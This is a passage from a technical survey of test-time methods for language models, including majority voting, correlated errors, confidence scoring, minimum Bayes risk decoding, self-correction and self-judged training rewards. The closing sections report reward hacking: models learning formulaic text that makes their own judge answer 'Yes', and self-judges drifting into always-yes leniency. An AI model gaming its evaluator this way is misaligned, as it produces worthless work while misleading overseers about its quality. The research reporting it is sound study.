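The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the voters are equally competent, choose independently between two options, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The chance of a correct majority then rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

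Repeated samples from one model are equally competent because they come from the same distribution, and they are independent once the question is fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this independence on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two samples' errors, measured against the average answer to the same question, was between −0.010 and +0.032, which is practically zero.

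Treating agreement as evidence of a right answer depends on three premises, any of which can fail. The model must be more likely to give the correct answer than any single wrong one. The voters must not share the same errors, or adding more voters will only repeat them. It must also be possible to tell when two outputs give the same answer, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

### Bias and sampling variation

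*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. Population-majority bias means that the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. Finite-sample variation means that the most common answer among the samples happens to differ from the model's most probable answer.

For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that one sample is correct and m the number of samples. Let B be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the more probable answer. The chance of a wrong vote is then

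U = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

When B is 0, this is V. When B is 1, it is 1 − V, because only an unlucky draw can rescue the correct answer. Wang and colleagues bound V with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. The sampled majority can differ from the more probable answer only if the share of correct samples lands on the other side of one half, so

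V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

At ρ = 0.6, the bound on the error is about 0.28 with 64 samples and 0.006 with 256. The bound is cautious, since the actual error with 64 samples is about 5%. At ρ = 0.4, the same bound applies to V, the chance of a correct vote, instead of the error. With 256 samples, the wrong answer wins at least 99.4% of the time, although a single sample is right 40% of the time.

Over a set of questions, the error rate of the vote approaches the share of questions on which ρ is below one half, and more samples cannot reduce that share. Wang and colleagues add that a search generally cannot detect this bias without outside supervision, since a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one. High agreement shows only that another batch of samples would probably lead to the same answer.

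When there are many possible answers, the correct one needs only a plurality. If it leads a particular rival by a margin g, the same inequality bounds the chance that the rival ties or overtakes it by exp(−mg²/2). With two answers, g equals 2ρ − 1, which gives the earlier bound. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, its strongest rival 20%, and scattered other answers the rest. A large enough vote is almost certainly right even though a single sample is wrong 70% of the time. The lead of 0.1 is half the lead at ρ = 0.6, so the bound for this rival needs four times as many samples to reach the same level.

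A vote therefore pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, and the overall result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. One sample is right 62.5% of the time, and a vote of five is right about 67% of the time. With 101 samples, accuracy falls to about 58%, because accuracy on the easy questions is already close to 100% while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. As more samples are added, overall accuracy approaches 50%.

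This example shows that accuracy does not always improve with the number of samples, contrary to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice and attributed this to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

### How often the majority is wrong

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports votes among 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three sets of mathematics problems, listed here from hardest to easiest. All figures are percentages.

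| Benchmark | Single sample correct | Vote correct | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 28.6 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 32.7 | 65.0 | 35.0 |

Voting roughly doubles accuracy or better on all three sets, but on the hardest one, four in five winning answers are wrong. A stronger model would do better than this small one, but the pattern should carry over because the correct answer is less often the most common one on harder questions.

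A small majority is some warning that the answer may be wrong. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) drew 64 samples per problem from two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, on a large set of competition mathematics. The larger the majority, the more often it was correct, and accuracy dropped sharply when the majority was small. On many problems, the majority was wrong even though at least one sample was correct. When the majority was very small, often none of the samples was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. *RESTRAIN* uses these patterns to weight answers during training.

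For other models, the level of agreement is a much less reliable warning of a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples on AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For OpenAI's gpt-4.1, agreement reached about 80% on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. An exploratory check on three of Anthropic's Claude models found similar overconfidence.

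One explanation for the difference is that training changes how well agreement indicates a right answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, covering 74,944 samples, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, which undermines the assumption that mistakes are spread across many different answers. Where the possible answers were unlimited, models with reasoning on gave only 43% to 65% as many distinct answers as they did with it off. The effect persisted when Althoubi looked only at problems that each mode got wrong, so higher accuracy does not fully explain it.

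*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) found that higher agreement can accompany lower accuracy. It compared models trained by different forms of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, on problems unlike those in training. As agreement rose above 60%, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 60% to 89% under one method but fell from 53% to 43% under another. A threshold such as "trust the answer if 80% of samples agree" therefore needs to be checked on each model, which requires labelled answers.

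*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes of 64 samples with single samples for small models on hard science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the questions. This does not necessarily mean that it lowered the average score, because the count treats small and large losses alike. Neither the agreement nor the token-level uncertainty in a few initial samples identified in advance the questions on which voting would lower accuracy.

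### Errors shared between voters

More samples cannot remove a model's consistent mistakes, and varying the prompt, the easiest way to diversify the votes, had little effect in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). In a mathematics competition for AI systems, the paper tested prompts that told some voters to start with small cases and others to work backwards. These changes moved the score by at most about two points in either direction. By comparison, with eight votes each, the larger of two related OpenAI models scored 39.3 and the smaller 31.0.

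That paper measures the cost of shared errors by the effective number of votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1) × c),

where c is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At c = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only 1/c, or about 3.3.

This formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but it does not determine which answer wins. *Odds Law* (2026) addresses that more directly for two-answer votes. It proves that when voters share a cause of error, the chance of a wrong majority approaches, as votes are added, the chance that the shared cause pushes their accuracy below one half. If the cause never does so, correlation only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer. For repeated samples from one model, the shared cause is the question. Samples tend to be wrong together because some questions are hard, but they are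 independent once the question is fixed. The limit is then the share of questions whose population majority is wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

In some applications the samples hardly vary. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve accuracy for the groups with the highest error.

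Different models could provide more variety, but their votes come from outside the model being optimised, so the search is no longer strictly reward-free. Using several models also helps only if they make different mistakes, and often they do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, especially when the models were more accurate. In one dataset, models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

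*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because identifying that model requires an answer key. The 98.4% also overstates the models' combined knowledge, since with only a few options per question, some model will often be right by luck.

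*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models all failed on the same question, which caps the accuracy of any method that selects among their answers. On multiple-choice versions of GPQA, this almost never happened. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on some. Multiple-choice results therefore exaggerate how often a correct answer is available to select.

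Estimates of the remaining benefit vary widely. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models from seven families to judge what follows from short texts, and found that panels levelled off at 2.3 to 3.1 effective votes. Their accuracy was 8 to 22 points below what independent voters would have achieved. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) puts measured correlations between model families into a simplified model of voting. In that model, if each voter is right 80% of the time, adding unlimited voters would still leave 21% to 90% of a single voter's errors, lowering the error rate from 20% to between about 4% and 18%.

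Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different families may help so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and the correlation between these errors is c, they both accept a false claim at the rate

p1 × p2 + c × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4% of false claims. That rate rises to 9.8% when the correlation between their errors is c = 0.36, and it is still 8.2% at c = 0.26.

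Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and between model families, using simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The observed rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Reducing each model's error rate usually matters more than making the models less alike.

Checking for contradictions can also reveal some shared errors without labels. The search presents each model with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In one illustration, two models jointly accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four they accept only the false claim, which a check for contradictions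 cannot distinguish from a correct verdict.

### Scores of confidence

Voting uses only the final answers, but the model's probabilities also provide a way to score each sample. One such score is the total log-probability of the output, which has the bias towards short outputs described earlier. Most newer scores measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* uses self-certainty for training. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the output. Because a long solution contains many easy tokens, the average can be high even if the model was very uncertain at some point. DeepConf, a 2025 method by Fu and colleagues, instead scores stretches of text. It can rate a sample by its least confident stretch or by the end of the output, and either discard low-scoring samples or give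 them less weight in a vote.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, use the position of the uncertainty instead of its amount. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A high-entropy phase begins at a token among the top 1% by entropy and ends once two consecutive tokens fall within the bottom 80%. If phase n has length mn and midpoint pn in an output of L tokens, the entropy centroid is

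C = (sum of mn × pn) / (L × sum of mn).

If an output of 1,000 tokens has an uncertain phase of 40 tokens centred at position 200 and another of 10 tokens centred at 900, its centroid is 0.34. If the two phases swap positions, the centroid is 0.76. The method discards outliers, such as outputs that break off or repeat themselves, and returns the remaining output with the lowest centroid. Zhao and colleagues reason that a good solution shows exploration early and confidence afterwards, while late uncertainty suggests unresolved confusion. In an example with 64 outputs sampled for one question, the median centroid was about 0.47 for correct outputs and 0.55 for incorrect ones.

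The results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, are among the most favourable. The search chose from 64 outputs for each task, or 32 for programming tasks.

| Selection rule | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Agent tasks (τ²-Bench) | Logic puzzles (Synlogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single output | 76.5 | 81.2 | 54.9 | 63.1 |
| Self-certainty | 70.0 | 80.3 | 57.0 | 61.4 |
| Confidence at the end | 70.0 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
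| Least confident stretch | 73.3 | 81.3 | 49.0 | 64.3 |
| Lowest centroid | 90.0 | 83.6 | 65.0 | 67.4 |

Choosing the output with the lowest centroid beat the average single output in all 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. Choosing by self-certainty did so in only 15, no better than choosing at random. The size of the centroid's advantage is less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the 13.5-point gain there amounts to about four questions, and the gain on several other benchmarks was under two points. The main comparison also omits majority voting, the natural alternative on AIME. The centroid is more useful for programs and agent tasks, where outputs have no short answer to put to a vote.

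A search can also combine the two signals by letting confident samples count for more:

chosen answer = the answer a with the largest sum of wi over the samples that end in a,

where wi is the confidence of sample i. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe two versions. Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency uses the probability of the whole reasoning path, adjusted for length. Confidence Enhanced Reasoning scores the important intermediate steps and combines those scores, which is more complicated but less sensitive to doubts about unimportant words.

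Weights can change the winner only if they differ enough to overcome the difference in votes. If 36 samples support one answer and 28 another, the smaller group wins only if its average weight is at least 29% higher. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting would have gained at most 1.5 points on average even if it had been right every time the two disagreed.

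### Calibration and selection

Weighting answers by a model's confidence can give weak results even when that confidence is well calibrated. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is measured across many answers, so a calibrated score may not help in choosing between answers to one question.

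*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are correct, and all ten have a confidence score of 1. On the hard question, one response is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.9 for all 20 responses together, which looks excellent, but 0.5 for either question alone, because all responses to the same question have the same score. Changing the scores to 0.9 and 0.1 makes them perfectly calibrated, but they still don't help to choose between responses to the same question.

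Confidence that separates easy questions from hard ones can still help decide when to give no answer, ask a person or use more computation. Selecting a response requires confidence that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites evidence that methods with good overall calibration often distinguish them poorly. An overconfident score can select better than a well-calibrated one if it is higher for the correct response than for the incorrect ones.

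Even across questions, calibration is an incomplete test. A model that is right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 60%, but those scores would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence a model states in words, the agreement among its samples, and a score based on its internal activations. Their average calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that actual accuracy differed more between its high and low scores. Each signal was measured on a somewhat different set of questions, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

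The relationship between confidence and correctness can also reverse. In Althoubi's experiments, a higher log-probability for the answer could predict correctness with reasoning switched off and error with it switched on, in the same model. A search that always preferred the more confident answer would then favour wrong answers, and there would be no direct way to detect this without labelled answers.

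### Answers that cannot be matched exactly

A vote fails if the search treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A program can convert numbers to a common form. For sentences, the search can group outputs with the same meaning and count each group, which is called semantic clustering. The search often uses a language model to check whether two answers are equivalent. If the model is too strict, it splits the support for a correct answer among several small groups. If it is too lenient, it can merge answers that differ in an important detail and create a false majority.

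Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, add such a vote to a sampler that copies promising trajectories as it generates them. They merge identical outputs, because copies of one trajectory are not independent evidence for its answer. They then group the remaining outputs by meaning and return the answer with the most distinct trajectories behind it. Programs are grouped by how they behave on inputs that the model generates. Together with a change that preserves more varied trajectories, the vote matched or beat the earlier sampler in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 10.6 points. They attribute the gain in accuracy to the vote. The earlier sampler returned a single trajectory drawn by weight, so part of the improvement is the ordinary benefit of voting.

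Longer outputs may have no equivalents at all. Two good summaries of an article can overlap without having the same meaning. The search can then return the most typical output, the one most similar on average to the others. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers used in machine translation long before current language models, makes this precise. From N samples y1 to yN, it returns the candidate y with the highest value of

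(1/N) × [u(y, y1) + u(y, y2) + … + u(y, yN)],

where u measures the similarity of two outputs. If u is 1 for outputs with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, this is exactly a majority vote.

For example, four summaries might have similarities of 0.8 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.1 between D and each of the others. Each summary's total similarity to the other three is then 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B, 1.3 for C and 0.3 for D. The method returns A because it has the highest total, even though no two summaries agree completely.

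"Risk" here means the expected loss from returning an output that differs from the ideal one. Nobody knows the ideal output, so the model's own samples are used in its place. This creates a direct counterpart to population-majority bias, because if most of the summaries contain the same false statement, the most typical one probably does too. If D is the only original or especially perceptive summary, its low similarity to the others counts against it, so typicality is a poor guide for creative writing.

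The choice of u also affects whether the search is reward-free. Counting shared words or comparing what programs do requires no human judgements, but some measures of translation quality are models trained on human ratings. Using one of these as u brings in an external reward, even though the search only compares outputs with each other.

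## When a model judges its own answers

Majority voting and typicality favour answers that a model gives often, so they miss a correct answer that appears only once among 64 samples. Self-judgement could pick out that answer, because the model assesses the content of each output. Optimisation methods can use the verdict to select an output, guide a revision or reward the model in training.

### The generation-verification gap

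Selecting by the model's own verdicts improves the result only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. Let J be the average quality of a model's outputs, such as the share that are correct. Let w(x, y) be a weight based on the model's verdict, for example 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Weighting the model's distribution p by these verdicts gives

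q(y | x) = p(y | x) × w(x, y) / Z(x),

and the gap is J(q) − J(p).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Accepted correct answers make up 32% of all answers, and accepted wrong ones 18%. So 64% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero. As with confidence scores, the judge has to distinguish between answers to the same question, because Z(x) is computed separately for each question.

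A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

To measure the gap, they drew 128 answers per question from models that had only been pretrained, obtained one verdict on each answer, and compared accuracy before and after filtering. Only the comparison needs known answers. They reported results at the cut-off scores that worked best, so choosing the cut-off without labels would probably give slightly smaller gaps.

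On mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every kind of verdict. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Combining different kinds of verdict also widened the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the gap was 5.3 points when answers were filtered by the probability of the word "Correct", 2.8 when they were filtered by a score out of ten, and 7.7 when they had to pass both filters.

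Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. A more capable judge increased the gap, but a more capable writer reduced it, because its mistakes were harder to detect. When a model judges its own answers, it improves as both writer and judge, so a better model does not automatically have a larger gap.

### Where checking is easier than answering

Arithmetic puzzles are a favourable case for self-judgement. To make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, a solver has to search through combinations, but checking 3 × 7 + 25 takes one multiplication and one addition.

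For factual recall, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. A model that does not know who wrote an obscure novel also lacks the knowledge to check a proposed name. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 14% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model to 41% for the 72-billion-parameter one, but the gap stayed below one point for every model.

A model may struggle to check answers to a task even when checking them is simple in principle. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own judgements raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and did not improve with filtering. They suggest that smaller models struggle to check sudoku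 because pretraining contains few examples of it, though many of checking mathematics. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

### The arithmetic of revision

When the model revises an answer instead of selecting one, a wrong verdict can destroy a correct answer. Let a be the accuracy before revision, f the chance of fixing a wrong answer and h the chance of spoiling a right one. After one round, accuracy is

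a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f.

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − a)f > ah, that is, if a < f/(f + h). If f and h stay constant, each further round multiplies the gap between accuracy and f/(f + h) by 1 − f − h, so accuracy tends towards that value from any starting point.

If a model starts with accuracy a = 0.8, and each round fixes a fraction f = 0.2 of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction h = 0.1 of its right ones, its accuracy falls to 0.76 after one round and 0.73 after two, and then towards 0.67. Accuracy falls even though f is twice h, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same f and h, a model that started at 50% would improve to 55% after one round. In practice f probably falls from round to round, because the model fixes the easy mistakes first.

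### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, several groups reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own work. Self-Refine, Reflexion and RCI, for example, all alternate between feedback and a new attempt. RCI reportedly gained about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the evaluations of RCI and Reflexion had used the correct answers to stop revision as soon as an answer was right. They repeated the experiments with and without this rule, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The scores are percentages.

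| Model and test | First answer | Revision that stops at a correct answer | Revision without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The stopping rule sets h to zero, so accuracy cannot fall, and even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising.

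Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA dropped to 38.1% after the first round, so the model must have changed about half or more of its correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that asking the model to find problems pushes it to switch. The size of the drop depended on the wording of the request. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to report any serious problems lowered its GSM8K score from 91.5% to 88.0% in one round, while asking it to verify the answer and explain lowered it only to 91.0%. None of the wordings they tried improved on the first answer.

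They also found that some of the gains from revision came from a poor initial prompt. In a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine experiments, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the revision prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt had. When they put those requirements into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. Majority voting, which takes less compute than debate between copies of a model, scored 88.2% on GSM8K with nine responses, against 83.0% for debate.

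Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on some tasks exceptionally well suited to it. The last case fits the generation-verification gap, since a model can correct itself when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

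Later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods across eleven models, with about 100 questions per test. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), in which a model poses and answers checking questions about its draft, raised average scores by 5.8 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on competition mathematics, but lowered them by 1.4 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion without external tools lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points. Some of the gains again had a simpler explanation, because asking for step-by-step reasoning alone raised the GSM8K average from 86.5% to 92.0%, nearly matching CoVe's 92.2%.

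Tie and colleagues also measured the two rates in the revision formula. Using CoVe on three difficult tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revision helps if the starting accuracy is below about 84%. With each test's own rates and the model's initial scores, the formula predicts a rise from 32% to 51% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. On the other two tests, where Claude started at 81% and 88%, the predicted gain is only about 0.2 points.

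The large improvement on GPQA calls for some caution. First answers averaged 18.6% across all models, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the test kept its usual multiple-choice form, something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the initial scores, such as wrongly formatted answers, and revision may have fixed that.

### Reasoning models and trained checkers

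Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, because their training rewards long solutions that end correctly, so a separate round of review adds less. Tie and colleagues found that self-correction took considerably longer but left DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, close to its initial scores on most tests. They found larger gains for QwQ-32B, whose initial scores were low on several tests.

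These models are far behind the best systems of late 2026, which may be better at finding their own mistakes but also have less room for error. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes 40% of its wrong answers will lose accuracy overall if it spoils more than about 2% of its right ones. Some models can now correct their own reasoning, but an extra round of unaided review is still a poor default for a model that is usually right.

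Models can also be trained to check their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one group of small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The judging data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by accepting every solution. Both groups were rewarded using known answers, so neither method is reward-free.

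Training a model to judge answers improved its problem-solving about as much as training it to solve problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.7% after training as a judge and 20.2% after training as a solver. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% and 38.9% respectively, but the version trained as a judge used about a quarter as many tokens.

Chen and colleagues report that learning to solve did not improve judging in the same way. In tests on solutions written by another model, the difference was clearest for the smallest model. Training it as a solver left its judging accuracy at 46%, while training it as a judge raised accuracy to 62%. For the largest model, both kinds of training improved judging by about the same amount, from 64% to 69% or 70%. The asymmetry may therefore be partly a weakness of small models.

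General-purpose models can also judge long agent tasks without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line work. Accuracy rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%, well short of the 92.1% that a perfect judge would have reached. The judge is a different model from the writer, so its verdicts are external, but the result shows that a cheaper model can usefully check a stronger one's work.

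Kwok and colleagues' method of reading a judge's score would also work for self-judgement. An ordinary judge writes a single number, and in 27% of comparisons it gave both attempts the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which eliminated ties. When they judged one pair of attempts 100 times, the ordinary method scored the better attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The average over a 20-level scale was higher for the better attempt 77 times and for the worse one 23 times. The finer scores extracted more information from the judge but turned some ties into errors.

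Averaging 16 verdicts, rather than using only one, raised accuracy on pairs of attempts from 74.7% to 77.5%. Like repeated voting, averaging does not remove the judge's consistent mistakes.

### Biased and inflated scores

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Song and colleagues found that every model they tested gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, and they interpret this as self-bias. General leniency could also produce these scores, so identifying self-preference would require the same judge's scores for comparable answers by other writers.

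If a judge adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, its own answers keep the same ranking, so best-of-N is unaffected. The bonus does harm when many answers reach the top of the scale, where the judge can no longer rank them, or when the search compares the model's text with outside text. It also does harm if it is larger for text that the model finds more probable, because selecting by the judge's score then partly means selecting by likelihood and can reinforce the same confident mistakes.

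The order of the answers can also affect the model's choice. When Song and colleagues had models compare two answers, they chose the first one 56% of the time on average. This bias is easy to reduce by showing each answer equally often in each position, as Kwok and colleagues did in the first round of their comparisons.

Scores can also inflate over rounds of self-refinement even if the model has no preference for its own text. Suppose each draft's score is its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and the search keeps the highest-scoring draft. If the revisions do not change the quality, the search still favours drafts whose errors happen to raise their scores, so the best score rises by an average of 0.56 points after one revision, 1.16 after four and 1.54 after nine.

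Scoring the final draft again would remove this kind of inflation, but it would not correct a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge overrates a confident tone, for example, the search favours revisions that sound more confident, and the new score is too high for the same reason. Training on the judge's scores makes this problem worse, because the model can learn over thousands of examples which features raise the score.

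### Countdown and the meaning of external

The most encouraging result for self-judgement as a training reward comes from He and colleagues. They trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After a model wrote an expression, they prompted it to check the numbers, operators and result, and to return true or false.

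Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with one based on the average log-probability of their tokens, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judge. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct expressions kept rising.

He and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how they computed the reward, but most plausibly the model's verdict was the reward and they used a ground-truth scoring function only to measure its accuracy. They write that they used this function for "reward score computation", which, taken literally, would mean that the method relied on an external verifier. But they describe the self-verification score as the proxy reward used during training, and they compare the method with a separate run trained on true rewards. They also track how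 often the reward was accurate, which would have been pointless if it had come from the scoring function.

The accuracy of the verdicts settled above 50%, but this is limited evidence that they favoured correct expressions. A judge that accepted everything would score 60% once the model solved 60% of the puzzles, without distinguishing right expressions from wrong ones. The continued rise in truly correct expressions is better evidence.

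He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, because it relies on the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking an answer. Self-verification does differ from likelihood and voting, because whether an expression equals 46 does not depend on how often the model writes it. A careful check can therefore reward a rare correct answer that those methods would miss.

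They also argue that external rewards remain reliable as the model improves. This is true when a program evaluates the expression, but here the model evaluates it and can get it wrong. The verdicts also depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. Under the definition used here, a verdict from the model being optimised is a self-generated signal, however objective the question.

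### Learning to satisfy the judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a more general question. After the model solved a problem, they asked a judge model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of the reply "Yes" as the reward. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote and judged the answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching the result of training with known answers.

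Part of that rise probably came from learning the answer format, since an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. Still, the model's judgments of its own answers were good enough to replace labelled answers early in training.

The same approach can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in each training problem and a random answer in each test problem. Models rewarded for a correct answer learned to justify whatever answer the problem contained. When the judge instead assessed whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the model ignored the random answers and got over 80% of the test problems right. This experiment was not reward-free, because the training problems contained the true answers.

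When training on the original question continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write text that made its judge output "Yes". The solutions became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

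Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Giving the judge the true answer for just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

A model that judges itself during training can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call this always-yes collapse in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. Another model turned each instruction into a checklist, and the model being trained judged its own responses item by item. Its score on IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

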